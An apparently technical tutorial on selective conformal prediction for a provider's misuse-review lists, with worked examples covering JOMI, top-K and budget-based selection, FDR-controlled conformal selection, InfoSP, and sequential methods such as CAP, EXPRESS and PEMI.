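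The example also shows that strong coverage can enlarge the prediction set. Suppose the rule has also picked a second monitored account, with a harm score of 0.70, and the provider wants coverage to hold given the length of the list, which is two. When j has the imputed label 0, every swap raises the selection threshold to 0.80 and removes the second account from the list. The list then has at most one account, so no calibration account stays in the reference set for label 0. The cutoff becomes infinite, and the prediction set grows from {1} to {0,1}. Jin and Ren warn that conditioning on the length of the list may shrink the reference set, especially if the length varies a lot.

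### What the theorem guarantees

One of the two conditions in Jin and Ren's main theorem is permutation invariance, which means that reordering the calibration set does not change which accounts the rule picks. "Take the 200 highest harm scores" is permutation invariant because it does not use the calibration set. The rule in the table uses calibration labels, but it also qualifies because the highest harmless score is the same in any order. A rule that raises the threshold after three false alarms in a row does not qualify, because reordering the calibration set can change whether three false alarms occur in a row. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) extends the method to such rules by reordering the whole dataset instead of swapping pairs.

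The selection rule can also be partly random. If the provider fills 190 places by harm score and 10 by lottery, it can draw the lottery's random numbers once and reuse them in every rerun.

The other condition is that the n calibration accounts and account j are exchangeable, given the features of the other monitored accounts. This follows if all the accounts are exchangeable, as in the running example, where a lottery picks the calibration accounts. The condition then holds even if accounts depend on each other. For example, if one criminal group runs 50 nearly identical accounts, the lottery still gives each the same chance of landing in the calibration set.

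The condition takes the other monitored accounts as given, so they need not all resemble the calibration set. Suppose the provider has just opened in a new country, and 5,000 of the 100,000 monitored accounts come from there but none of the calibration accounts do. The condition probably fails for those 5,000 but can still hold for the other 95,000. If it does, the guarantee would still apply to them, because the proof treats one monitored account at a time.

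Under both conditions, strong selection-conditional coverage is at least 1 − α for any selection taxonomy. This coverage is a probability over repeated draws of the calibration and monitored accounts, counting only draws in which the rule picks account j and the list belongs to 𝔖. As in split conformal prediction, the classifier needs separate training data but does not have to be accurate.

If nonconformity scores are never tied, there is also an upper bound on coverage:

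1 − α + E[ 1 / (1 + |R_j(Y_j)|) ],

where |R_j(Y_j)| is the size of the reference set for the true label. With 40 accounts in the reference set, the excess is at most 1/41, so coverage at α = 0.1 is between 90% and about 92.4%. (The fixed-threshold example had coverage of 95% because many of its scores are tied.) With four accounts the bound is 110%, which says nothing, and the prediction set in fact always contains both labels. Small reference sets thus make the method overly cautious, but they do not make it invalid.

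### Why it works

The proof starts with an unordered bag containing the n calibration accounts and account j, all with their true labels. The features of the other monitored accounts are also known, but which account in the bag is in position j is not. By exchangeability, each of the n + 1 accounts is in that position with probability 1/(n+1).

An account in the bag is "pickable" if the rule would pick it when it sits in position j and the other n accounts form the calibration set. Permutation invariance ensures that this depends only on which account is in position j, not on how the others are arranged. The bag alone therefore determines which accounts are pickable. Let q be the number of pickable accounts.

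The provider never sees the bag with all its labels, but swapping finds the same pickable accounts when the imputed label is the true one. Each swap puts one calibration account in position j and leaves the other n accounts as the calibration set. The reference set for the true label, plus account j, is therefore exactly the group of q pickable accounts. The group would be the same with any of the q accounts in position j.

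The rule picks position j only when one of these q accounts sits there, which has probability q/(n+1). Given that it does, each of the q has probability

(1/(n+1)) / (q/(n+1)) = 1/q

of being the one. Every rank within the group is therefore equally likely, and the true label stays in the set if the account's nonconformity score is among the k = ⌈(1−α)q⌉ smallest. Without ties, this has probability k/q, which is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/q. Since q = 1 + |R_j(Y_j)|, averaging over all possible bags gives both bounds. For a general taxonomy, "pickable" also requires that the resulting list belong to 𝔖.

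If account j in the table is harmful, the bag has seven accounts, five of which are pickable. Those five have harm scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60, and nonconformity scores of 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60. At α = 0.4, the prediction set contains the true label if any of the first three is in position j and misses it if either of the last two is. Coverage is therefore 3/5, which equals the 60% target.

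Coverage depends only on whether the true label passes its own comparison, so the argument can leave out the wrong label's reference set. That reference set does affect how informative the prediction set is.

### Exact coverage by randomising

A randomised version brings coverage to exactly 1 − α, even with ties or a small reference set. It draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for account j and calculates, for each label y,

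p_j(y) = [ #{i ∈ R_j(y) : V_i > V(X_j, y)} + U × (1 + #{i ∈ R_j(y) : V_i = V(X_j, y)}) ] / (1 + |R_j(y)|).

Here # means "the number of". Label y stays in the prediction set if p_j(y) > α. A low p_j(y) means few accounts in the reference set fit their own labels as badly as account j fits y.

Jin and Ren print the condition as p_j(y) ≤ 1 − α instead. This gives the same coverage, because the value for the true label is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but it would keep the worst-fitting labels and drop the best-fitting ones. Zheng and Jin state the condition correctly.

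In the six-account example at α = 0.1, the ordinary version always returns {0,1}. In the randomised version, p_j(0) is U/3, so label 0 is excluded if U is 0.3 or less. The value for label 1 is (2 + U)/5, which always exceeds 0.1. The set is therefore {1} with probability 30% and {0,1} otherwise. If the reference sets for both labels were empty, the method would return {0,1} with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise, whatever the account had done, so coverage would be exact but meaningless. A provider might also find it hard to explain to an account holder that a random number decided whether "harmless" remained a possibility.

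### What the reruns cost

Jin and Ren put the worst-case cost at the number of possible labels times the number of monitored accounts times the number of calibration accounts, multiplied by the cost of running the rule once. Only the accounts on the review list need prediction sets. In the running example this means

2 × 200 × 20,000 = 8,000,000 reruns.

If each run of the rule took a hundredth of a second, all the runs would take about 22 hours on one machine. If the rule were a slow optimisation program that took a minute per run, they would take about 15 years, although a provider could do many runs in parallel.

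A rule that uses only the features of accounts needs half as many reruns, because the imputed label cannot affect its choices and both labels therefore have the same reference set. For several common rules, including lists of fixed length, Jin and Ren derive the reference set without any reruns.

### When JOMI and the Mondrian method agree

Jin and Ren present JOMI as generalising the Mondrian method to several test accounts and to selection rules that are not symmetric. With a single monitored account and a rule that treats all n + 1 accounts symmetrically, the two methods give the same prediction set. In that case, "selected" and "not selected" are ordinary Mondrian categories, and a calibration account passes the swap test exactly when it is in the "selected" category.

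The Mondrian and swapping methods also give the same prediction sets when the threshold is fixed, however many accounts the provider monitors. When account i is swapped into position j, the rule picks it if its harm score is above the threshold, and the rest of the list stays the same. The reference set is therefore the roughly 40 calibration accounts above 0.55, which the Mondrian method would also use.

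Zheng and Jin explain why swaps are enough for a symmetric rule. In principle, one would have to consider all (n+1)! orderings of the calibration accounts and account j. But if the order of the calibration accounts affects neither the rule nor the nonconformity score, all n! orderings with the same account in position j give the same result. That leaves n + 1 different cases: the original data and one swap for each calibration account.

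## Top-K lists, review budgets and tested thresholds

A team that has room to review K accounts can choose the K with the highest harm scores, which is called top-K selection. Under this rule, a single cutoff on the harm score gives the reference set without rerunning the selection. A program that allocates reviewer hours across accounts still needs those reruns.

### The highest score that missed the list

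Suppose five monitored accounts have harm scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, and two can be reviewed. The rule picks the accounts with scores of 0.95 and 0.90. Six calibration accounts have scores of 0.97, 0.92, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. Jin and Ren prove that the reference set consists of the calibration accounts that score above the highest-scoring monitored account that was not picked. That account has a score of 0.60, so the reference set contains the four calibration accounts with scores of 0.97, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.70.

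Two swaps with the account at 0.90 confirm this. If the calibration account at 0.70 replaces it, the monitored scores are 0.95, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, and the calibration account takes second place on the list. If the calibration account at 0.50 replaces it instead, the account at 0.60 takes second place and the calibration account doesn't make the list.

A cutoff of 0.90, the lowest score on the list, would keep only two calibration accounts. It would drop the accounts that scored 0.85 and 0.70, although both would have made the list.

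Bao and colleagues use the same cutoff and explain it by leaving out the reviewed account. If the account at 0.90 or the one at 0.95 is left out, the second-highest remaining monitored score is 0.60. An account in either position must therefore score above 0.60 to be selected for review, whether it is the original monitored account or a calibration account swapped in.

Every swap that passes also leaves the same positions on the list. Conditioning on the exact list therefore gives top-K selection strong coverage without removing any accounts from the reference set.

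### How many labelled accounts this takes

If no scores are tied, the reference set for a top-K list has on average

(K + 1) × n / (m + 1)

accounts, where n is the number of calibration accounts and m the number of monitored ones. For 200 places, 100,000 monitored accounts and 20,000 calibration accounts, this is about 40. In the running example the highest score that misses the list is 0.3, so the reference set and the prediction sets are the same as under the fixed threshold of 0.55.

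With 4,000 calibration accounts, the average size of the reference set drops to about eight. At α = 0.1, the reference set needs at least nine accounts to rule anything out, and the chance of getting that many is roughly 40%. Raising that chance to 95% takes a little over 7,000 calibration accounts. At α = 0.01, the reference set needs at least 99 accounts, which would take about 49,000 calibration accounts.

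The provider doesn't need to review every calibration account. A top-K rule selects accounts using only their harm scores, and the calculation uses labels only for accounts in the reference set. For example, the provider could draw 20,000 accounts at random, score them all, and fully review only the 40 or so above the cutoff.

### Thresholds from quantiles

Some teams prefer to set a threshold from the distribution of scores. A joint quantile rule pools the calibration and monitored scores and selects every monitored account above a given quantile of the pool. Swapping a calibration account with a monitored one doesn't change the pool, so the threshold stays the same. The reference set is the calibration accounts above the threshold.

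In the small example, a rule that flags the top four of all eleven scores has a threshold of 0.85, the fifth-highest score. It picks the monitored accounts with scores of 0.95 and 0.90, as top-K selection did. But only two calibration accounts, with scores of 0.97 and 0.92, are above 0.85, so the reference set has two accounts instead of four. The same review list can therefore require different prediction sets, depending on the rule that produced it. A provider that keeps the list but not the exact rule cannot work out which reference set applies.

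A calibration quantile rule takes its threshold from the calibration scores alone, so swapping a calibration account with the monitored account can move the threshold. Suppose the threshold is the third-highest calibration score, again 0.85, and the calibration account with 0.85 changes places with the monitored account at 0.90. The third-highest calibration score is now 0.90, and the account with 0.85 is below it. Jin and Ren prove that, despite these shifts, the reference set is always the calibration accounts above the original threshold.

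With 20,000 calibration accounts, 100,000 monitored ones and no ties, the three rules behave as follows. The "give or take" figures are standard deviations.

| Rule | Accounts on the review list | Accounts in the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 highest monitored scores | always 200 | about 40, give or take 7 |
| Monitored accounts among the 240 highest scores overall | about 200, give or take 6 | 240 minus the length of the list |
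| Monitored accounts above the 41st-highest calibration score | about 205, give or take 35 | always 40 |

A team with a fixed staff would probably prefer the top-K rule. The calibration quantile rule suits a provider that cares more about a dependable reference set and can handle extra reviews in some weeks.

Bao and colleagues also cover thresholds that depend on calibration data, but they prove only that the FCR is close to its target. Their bound requires nγ ≥ 256 log n, where n is the number of calibration accounts and γ is the share of monitored accounts on the list. With 20,000 calibration accounts, the list would have to include almost 13% of monitored accounts, which means about 12,700 reviews a week instead of 200. The exact result from swapping is much more useful for misuse review, where lists are a tiny share of all accounts.

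### Spending a budget of reviewer hours

Reviews differ in length. A provider may therefore want the list with the highest total harm score that fits into the available hours:

maximise the sum of h_j over accounts j on the list,
subject to the sum of t_j over the same accounts ≤ B,

where h_j is the harm score, t_j the expected review time and B the budget. This is the knapsack problem, named for a hiker who has to choose what to pack. The review times must be estimates that the provider can make before the review, by the same method for calibration and monitored accounts.

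Suppose the budget is five hours and there are four monitored accounts:

| Account | Harm score | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 4 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 |
| D | 0.3 | 1 |

The best list is B, C and D, with a total of 1.4. Account A has the highest score but takes up too much time, and A and D together reach only 1.2.

Here, the harm-score cutoff for the reference set depends on an account's review time. To take B's place and stay selected, a calibration account needs a score above v(5) − v(5 − t), where t is its review time in hours and v(b) is the best total that A, C and D can reach in b hours. The cutoff is 0.3 for a one-hour account, 0.4 for two hours, 0.7 for three and 0.9 for four. A calibration account with a score of 0.35 and a one-hour review therefore belongs in the reference set, while one with a score of 0.85 and a four-hour review does not.

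Strong coverage shrinks the reference set under this rule. If the provider wants coverage to hold given that the list has three accounts, only two-hour accounts can stay in the reference set for B. A one-hour newcomer leaves room for A, and the list shrinks to two. Newcomers that need three or four hours also leave room for only one other account.

In general, the provider has to rerun the solver for each swap. The running example needs 4 million reruns, which would take 46 days on one machine at one second each. If review times are whole hours, a standard exact method can find v(b) for every budget in a single pass. The provider then needs one pass per reviewed account, and each pass replaces 20,000 reruns.

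The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Jin and Ren use an approximate solver in their experiments. Their guarantee still holds, because it requires only that the selection be a fixed procedure that ignores the order of the calibration set, and that the reruns use the same procedure. A poor solver wastes reviewer hours, but coverage on its list is still at least 1 − α.

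Some common engineering shortcuts would break this condition. A solver that stops after ten seconds may return a different list when the machine is busy, so limiting the number of steps is safer. Starting each rerun from the original list saves time, but the result then depends on the original data as well as the swapped data. The provider also can't use a faster, less thorough solver for the reruns than for the real list.

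### Testing each account for harmlessness

All the rules so far fix the length of the list, a threshold or a budget, but don't limit the share of harmless accounts on the list. Conformal selection limits the expected share, called the false discovery rate (FDR). *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) introduced it for tasks such as screening job applicants and drug candidates. The user sets a limit q, and the method returns a list with an FDR of at most q, counting the share as zero when the list is empty.

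The method calculates a p-value for each monitored account, which is small if the account would be unusual for a harmless one. In the version that Jin and Ren use, the p-value for account j is

p_j = (1 + number of harmless calibration accounts with a harm score of at least h_j) / (n + 1).

The original version allows any nonconformity score that does not decrease when the label goes from 0 to 1. Jin and Candès recommend a "clipped" score, M × y − h, with a large constant M. The constant excludes harmful calibration accounts from the comparison, so only harmless ones count, as in the formula above.

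The chance that an account is both harmless and has a p-value of at most t is at most t. Unlike with a textbook p-value, the chance of such a low value among harmless accounts alone may exceed t. A fixed threshold of t therefore limits the expected number of harmless accounts on the list to m × t, but does little to limit their share of the list.

To control the share, the method uses a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995:

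1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m.
3. Put the k accounts with the smallest p-values on the list. If no k qualifies, the list is empty.

The cutoff qk/m keeps the estimated share of harmless accounts on the list at or below q. If the list includes every account with a p-value up to p, we expect at most about mp of them to be harmless. For a list of k accounts, the estimated share is therefore mp/k, which is at most q when p is at most qk/m. The procedure returns the longest list that meets this condition.

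In the running example, there are four lists to consider:

| List | Harmless calibration accounts at or above the score | Estimated share harmless | Expected true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 accounts with a score of 1.0 | 2 | 30% | 20% |
| 150 accounts with 0.7 or more | 12 | 43% | 40% |
| 200 accounts with 0.6 or more | 14 | 37.5% | 35% |
| 300 accounts with 0.3 or more | 24 | 42% | 40% |

With q = 0.4, the procedure returns the list of 200. With q = 0.35, it returns the 50 accounts with a score of 1.0, and with q = 0.2, it returns no accounts.

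The estimates are too high because of the 1 in the p-value formula. Each calibration account stands for five monitored ones, so the 1 adds five harmless accounts to every estimate. At q = 0.1, no list of fewer than 50 accounts can pass, however good the classifier is. With only 4,000 calibration accounts, the minimum list size is 250, which is more than the number of harmful accounts in the batch.

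The Bonferroni correction is a cruder alternative that selects only accounts with a p-value of at most q/m, which is one in a million when q = 0.1. With 20,000 calibration accounts, the smallest possible p-value is about one in 20,000, so the list would always be empty.

### What the FDR guarantee covers

Jin and Candès prove that the FDR is at most q if all accounts are independent draws from one distribution. They also prove a version for exchangeable accounts without ties, which covers random draws without replacement from a finite list, as in the provider's lottery. Both results hold even if the classifier is inaccurate, though a bad classifier leads to short or empty lists.

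The guarantee is weaker if the provider weights the calibration accounts to correct for differences from the monitored accounts. *Almost Controlled* (2026) proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can then exceed its limit in finite samples, although the paper's construction uses extreme weights. A modified procedure by Jin and Candès keeps exact control with weights.

The FDR is also an average over repeated draws, but the manager may want to know about this week's list. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives an upper bound on the actual share of harmless accounts on the list that holds with a chosen probability. If every monitored account's true label were known, the ranks of these accounts among the calibration accounts would have the same joint distribution as ranks of random numbers, which a computer can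 simulate without any data. The simulation shows how many accounts could plausibly rank low by chance, and this number also limits how many harmless ones can be on the list.

For a p-value threshold fixed in advance at 15/20,001, the expected number of harmless accounts on the list is at most 75. The same ranks imply that the number is at most about 103 with 90% probability. If the list has 200 accounts, the limit on the harmless share is 37.5% based on the expected number and just over half based on the 90% bound.

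Song and colleagues' bound holds for all thresholds at once. It is looser than this one, but it lets the analyst choose a threshold after seeing the data. The ordinary FDR guarantee doesn't allow that. If an analyst starts with q = 0.05, finds too few accounts and raises q until the list is long enough, the final q is no longer a valid limit on the FDR. A review team with places to fill seems likely to do this.

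### Why the two labels need different reference sets

Conformal selection produces a list of accounts, and the provider may still want a prediction set for each one. JOMI can supply these sets, but the list depends on the calibration labels, so the reference sets for labels 0 and 1 can differ.

In the running example with q = 0.4, a list of 300 is acceptable only if the number of harmless calibration accounts with a score of at least 0.3, plus one, is at most 24. The actual figure is 25, so the rule picks 200 accounts instead. In a swap, the figure falls by one if the calibration account that leaves is harmless and scores at least 0.3, and rises by one if account j enters the calibration set with label 0.

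| Label tried for account j | Calibration account that leaves | Figure for the list of 300 | Lowest score that gets a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmless | 24 | 0.3 |
| 1 | harmful | 25 | 0.6 |
| 0 | harmless | 25 | 0.6 |
| 0 | harmful | 26 | 0.6 |

For label 0, the reference set is the 40 calibration accounts with scores of 0.6 or more. For label 1, it also includes the ten harmless accounts with a score of 0.3, for a total of 50. At α = 0.1, both cutoffs happen to be 0.7, so the prediction sets are the same as for top-K selection.

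Conditioning on the length of the list would matter more. When label 1 is tried and a harmless account leaves the calibration set, the list grows from 200 to 300. If the provider wants coverage to hold given a length of 200, the reference set for label 1 loses all 24 harmless accounts and keeps only the 26 harmful ones.

Jin and Ren show that two reference sets are always enough for this rule and give formulas for them, so the provider doesn't need to rerun the procedure for every swap. The number of steps grows at most in proportion to m(m + n).

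### Escalating accounts whose prediction set is {1}

A provider might also calculate ordinary prediction sets for every account and escalate those whose set is {1}. Marginal coverage doesn't bound the error rate among the escalated accounts. In a drug-screening dataset where 3% of candidates were active, Jin and Candès found that about 80% of the {1} sets were wrong at 90% coverage.

In the running example at α = 0.1, the provider would escalate the 50 accounts with a score of 1.0, and about 20% of their sets would be wrong.

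JOMI treats the first round of sets as a selection rule and calculates a second set for each escalated account. The rule uses calibration labels only through the first-round cutoff, and a swap can move that cutoff by at most one place in the sorted list of nonconformity scores, so Jin and Ren need to check only three cutoffs, the original and its two neighbours. Their shortcut may keep a few labels that the full method would exclude, but only those with first-round nonconformity scores between the neighbouring cutoffs.

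About ten calibration accounts have a harm score of 1.0, eight of them harmful and two harmless. At α = 0.1, the second-round cutoff is the largest of their ten nonconformity scores, 1.0, so all 50 escalated accounts get {0,1}. The provider escalated these accounts because "harmless" seemed ruled out, but correcting for selection puts "harmless" back in their prediction sets. At α = 0.3, the cutoff drops to zero and the accounts keep {1}.

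### Choosing the list and the sets together

Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, avoid this awkward result by calibrating the list and the sets together. The user first defines which sets count as informative, for example those that exclude label 0. Their InfoSP method then returns only accounts with informative sets, and keeps the FCR at or below α:

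1. For each account, find the smallest error level at which its ordinary prediction set becomes informative. If the set has to exclude label 0, this level is the p-value for label 0.
2. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these levels, with limit α. The result is the review list S.
3. Recalculate the prediction set of each account on the list at the stricter error level α|S|/m, where |S| is the length of the list.

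If every set on the list excludes label 0 (harmless), then every harmless account on the list has a wrong set. The share of harmless accounts is therefore at most the share of wrong sets, so the FCR bound also limits the FDR.

In the running example at α = 0.1, InfoSP returns no accounts, whereas JOMI returns 50 accounts, each with the set {0,1}. At α = 0.3, both return the 50 accounts with the set {1}. InfoSP suits a provider that can leave review places empty when the evidence is weak, while JOMI suits one whose list is already fixed, perhaps by a budget or a legal duty to review certain cases.

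If "informative" means any set with a single label, the list will consist almost entirely of ordinary accounts with the set {0}. These sets are nearly always right, so most of the few accounts with {1} could be harmless without pushing the FCR above α. That would bring back the original problem with marginal coverage.

InfoSP can also be too cautious. At α = 0.4 it still returns only 50 accounts, while conformal selection returns 200. The standard InfoSP p-value for label 0 counts every calibration account whose label fits it at least as badly as label 0 fits the account being tested. This includes harmful accounts that look innocent. Fourteen of these have scores of 0.3 or less, and counting them raises the estimated error for the list of 200 from 37.5% to 72.5%.

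Gazin and colleagues offer a second method, InfoSCOP, which first removes accounts that have little chance of making the list. It uses part of the calibration set to choose which monitored accounts and which of the other calibration accounts to keep, then runs InfoSP on those. Suppose half the calibration set is used for this first step, and only accounts with a score of 0.6 or more are kept. That leaves 200 monitored accounts and about 20 calibration accounts, seven of them harmless. The p-value of an account with a score of 0.6 is now 8/21, or 38%, and at α = 0.4 all 200 accounts make the list with the set {1}.

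InfoSP can also use class-calibrated p-values, which compare label 0 only with harmless calibration accounts. This version would return all 200 accounts at α = 0.4 without an initial selection. It also stays valid if the share of harmful accounts changes between calibration and monitoring, provided that accounts in each class still look like earlier accounts in that class. A provider facing a sudden wave of abuse might value that validity more than a longer list.

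Two later methods are meant to recover accounts that InfoSP leaves out. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) notes that InfoSP is especially conservative when few accounts can have informative sets, as is normal in misuse review, and derives a replacement from a theory of optimal selection. *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026) proposes InfoSP+, which in one comparison reported nearly as many sets as uncorrected selection while keeping the FCR below 10%.

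## When the order of past cases affects who is flagged

Many review rules respond to recent events. A team may lower its threshold after a confirmed case of misuse, or raise it when most of the day's review slots are filled. If those recent cases also serve as calibration data, the rule depends on their order, and JOMI's guarantee no longer applies. Newer methods compare whole reorderings of the history instead of swapping two accounts.

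### A condition on the rule and a condition on the data

Permutation invariance is a property of the selection rule and exchangeability is a property of the data, so either can hold without the other. A rule that selects the 200 accounts with the highest harm scores is permutation invariant even if the calibration accounts date from last year, when attacks looked different. Coverage can still fail in that case because the accounts are not exchangeable. A lottery makes the accounts exchangeable, but a rule that raises its threshold after three false alarms in a row still depends on the order of the cases. Reordering methods solve this dependence on order, but not a lack of exchangeability.

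A rule that never uses labelled cases is automatically invariant to their order, even if it depends on the order in which monitored accounts arrive. Suppose the provider checks accounts one at a time and raises the threshold as review places run out. If the calibration set is a separate sample that the rule never uses, reordering it doesn't change who is flagged. But if the provider adds past monitored accounts to the calibration set, the rule depends on the order of the calibration cases, because those accounts took up review places and so affected the threshold.

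Rules that give more weight to recent cases also depend on order. Suppose the provider flags an account if its harm score exceeds the average of the previous two scores, which are 0.2 and then 0.6. The plain average is 0.4 in either order. If the more recent score counts twice as much, the average is about 0.47, but it would be about 0.33 with the order reversed. Under this weighting, an account with a score of 0.45 would be flagged only if the order were reversed. Alerts that follow the last confirmed case also depend on order, since reordering the history can change which case came last.

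### Why swapping two accounts is not enough

An example with three accounts shows what goes wrong. The accounts arrive one at a time in random order, and the provider learns each account's label before the next arrives.

| Harm score | True label | Nonconformity of the true label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | harmful | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | harmful | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | harmless | 0.7 |

Suppose the rule flags the current account if its score exceeds the previous one. If the scores arrive in the order 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, the rule flags the account with 0.7. Swapping that account with the one at 0.6 gives 0.2, 0.7, 0.6, and swapping it with the one at 0.2 gives 0.7, 0.6, 0.2. In both cases the last score is lower than the one before it, so the rule would not flag the last account. The reference set is therefore empty, and the prediction set is {0,1} at every error level.

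An empty reference set makes the result uninformative but not wrong. With other rules, swapping can produce sets that miss the true label too often. Suppose the provider reviews the next account whenever the previous two scores were rising, which might indicate a wave of abuse. Three of the six possible orders lead to a review, and each puts a different account last. At α = 0.5:

- If the account with 0.7 is last, only the swap with 0.6 preserves the review. The cutoff is 0.4, and the set misses the true label, whose nonconformity is 0.7.
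- If the account with 0.2 is last, again only the swap with 0.6 preserves the review. The cutoff is 0.4, and the set misses the true label, whose nonconformity is 0.8.
- If the account with 0.6 is last, both swaps preserve the review. The cutoff is 0.8, and the set contains the true label.

Coverage is therefore one in three, although the target is 50%.

### CAP and its error

The first methods for sequential review dealt with a narrower class of rules, called decision-driven rules. These may use the current account's features, but they depend on past accounts only through whether each was selected. For example, a decision-driven rule can use a threshold that rises with the number of reviews so far. The class excludes thresholds that depend on what those reviews found, as well as the rule that compares the current score with the previous one.

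Bao, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *CAP*, proposed a way to choose calibration accounts for such rules. (CAP stands for "calibration after adaptive pick".) It keeps a past account if two conditions hold:

1. The current rule would select the past account.
2. The rule in force when the past account arrived would have made the same decision about the current account.

The second condition is meant to ensure that swapping the two accounts leaves the rest of the history unchanged. If the earlier decision stays the same after the swap, so do all later thresholds. Bao and colleagues concluded that CAP has selection-conditional coverage of at least 1 − α and controls the FCR.

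*Online Selective Conformal Inference* (Sale and Ramdas, 2025) uses a theoretical argument and a simulation to show that the coverage claim is false. The error also appears in a small example with the same three accounts. Suppose the provider can review at most two of them. It reviews the first account if its score exceeds 0.4. The threshold for the second account is 0.65 if the first was reviewed and 0.4 otherwise. The third account is reviewed if a place is still free, whatever its score.

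The third account gets a review in five of the six orders. The exception is 0.6, 0.7, 0.2, where the first two accounts take both places. The table shows what happens to the third account's prediction set at α = 0.5, and includes EXPRESS, the method Sale and Ramdas proposed instead.

| Order of arrival | Accounts CAP keeps | CAP set contains the true label? | Accounts EXPRESS keeps | EXPRESS set contains the true label? |
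|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 | no | 0.6 | no |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.7 | yes | 0.7 | yes |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.6 | no | none | yes |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.2 | yes | none | yes |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6 | no | none | yes |

All five orders are equally likely, so CAP's coverage is 40%, below the target of 50%.

In the fourth row, CAP compares the current account, 0.6, with 0.7 and 0.2. Swapping 0.6 and 0.7 gives the third row, where CAP compares 0.7 with 0.6 but no longer with 0.2. The rank argument behind conformal prediction works only if the group of accounts being compared stays the same no matter which member is the current one. CAP does not guarantee this because it checks each pair separately.

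The published version of *CAP* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2025) adds a second symmetry condition, which requires that the other accounts CAP keeps also stay the same after a swap. Bao and colleagues prove that the two conditions together give selection-conditional coverage for independent draws from one distribution. The 2024 pick rule does not satisfy the second condition, as the example shows, so a provider that uses CAP should check which version its software follows.

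### EXPRESS: identical decisions throughout

EXPRESS, the "exchangeability-preserving strategy", keeps a past account only if the current rule would select it and every earlier rule would have made the same decision about it as about the current account. The kept accounts and the current one can therefore swap places in any way without changing any decision. CAP checks for matching decisions only under the rule in force when the past account arrived.

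This gives strong coverage, which holds given the whole sequence of past decisions. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025), the preprint of Sale and Ramdas's paper, also proves that the method keeps the FCR at or below α.

The drawback is that few accounts may qualify for comparison. In the example, EXPRESS finds no comparison account in three of the five orders, so its prediction set for those orders is {0,1}. In misuse review, a threshold that moves up and down divides the harm scores into bands. EXPRESS can compare an account only with others in the same band. If the threshold has been at 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 during the week and is now back at 0.55, an account scoring 0.6 can be compared only with accounts scoring between 0.55 and 0.65. The running example has about ten calibration accounts in this band, barely more than the nine needed at α = 0.1. Each new threshold value can divide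 the bands further.

Sale and Ramdas suggest two variants. K-EXPRESS compares decisions only at the last k time points, and takes calibration accounts only from those points and from any separate labelled sample. EXPRESS-M builds one prediction set with EXPRESS and another from the separate sample alone, then keeps the labels that appear in both. It splits the error level α between the two sets, using α/√t for the separate-sample set at time t and the rest for the EXPRESS set.

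The simplest solution for the provider in the running example may be to use the separate sample on its own. Its 20,000 calibration accounts come from a lottery, and a decision-driven rule need not use them. The provider can apply the current threshold to these accounts and calculate the cutoff from those that pass. This also has strong coverage, but the sample does not grow with each week's reviews, so a strict threshold may leave too few accounts however long the monitoring has run.

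### PEMI: keeping every reordering with the same outcome

Zheng and Jin's Permutation-based Mondrian Conformal Inference (PEMI) works with any selection rule, including one that depends on the order of past labels. For a flagged account and a possible label y, the procedure is as follows.

1. Treat y as the current account's label.
2. Draw M random reorderings of the whole history, including the current account.
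3. Apply the selection rule to each reordering. Whichever account is now last plays the part of the current account, and the rule cannot see its label.
4. Keep the reorderings in which the rule flags the last account, and add the original order. These form the reference set R(y).
5. Calculate a p-value and keep y in the prediction set if it exceeds α.

The p-value is

p(y) = #{π ∈ R(y) : V_π ≥ V_0} / |R(y)|,

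where V_π is the nonconformity of the account that reordering π puts last, and V_0 is that of the current account with label y. A low p-value again means that y fits the current account unusually badly.

Consider again the rule that flags an account if its score exceeds the previous one, with the scores arriving in the order 0.2, 0.6, 0.7. No swap preserves the flag, but three of the six orderings do, if we count the original:

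- 0.2, 0.6, 0.7
- 0.6, 0.2, 0.7
- 0.7, 0.2, 0.6

The account with 0.7 is last in two of them and the account with 0.6 is last in one. Trying label 0 for the current account gives nonconformity scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4. Two of the three are at least 0.7, so p(0) = 2/3. Label 1 gives scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, all at least 0.3, so p(1) = 1. PEMI could exclude label 0 at error levels of 2/3 or more, whereas the swap method cannot exclude it at any level. Three accounts are too few for a useful result, but the example shows that a reference set of reorderings can contain information that swaps do not provide.

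PEMI also corrects the undercoverage under the "rising scores" rule. Its reference set contains three orderings, each with a different account last. The p-values for the true labels are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so at α = 0.5 the prediction set misses the true label in only one of three cases.

As with JOMI, the two possible labels can have different reference sets if the rule uses labels. Suppose the provider flags an account whenever the previous one turned out to be harmful. The accounts again arrive in the order 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, and the first two are harmful. Four of the six orderings have a harmful account in second place if the current account is harmless, and all six do if it is harmful.

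### Why a random sample of reorderings is enough

A history of just 21 accounts has about 5 × 10¹⁹ orderings, so a provider cannot check them all. Zheng and Jin prove that a random sample is enough. If the accounts are exchangeable, then for any selection rule, any nonconformity score and any number M of sampled reorderings fixed in advance,

P(the prediction set contains the true label | the rule flags the account) ≥ 1 − α.

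The same bound holds when the provider uses every ordering. A randomised version, like JOMI's, has coverage of exactly 1 − α.

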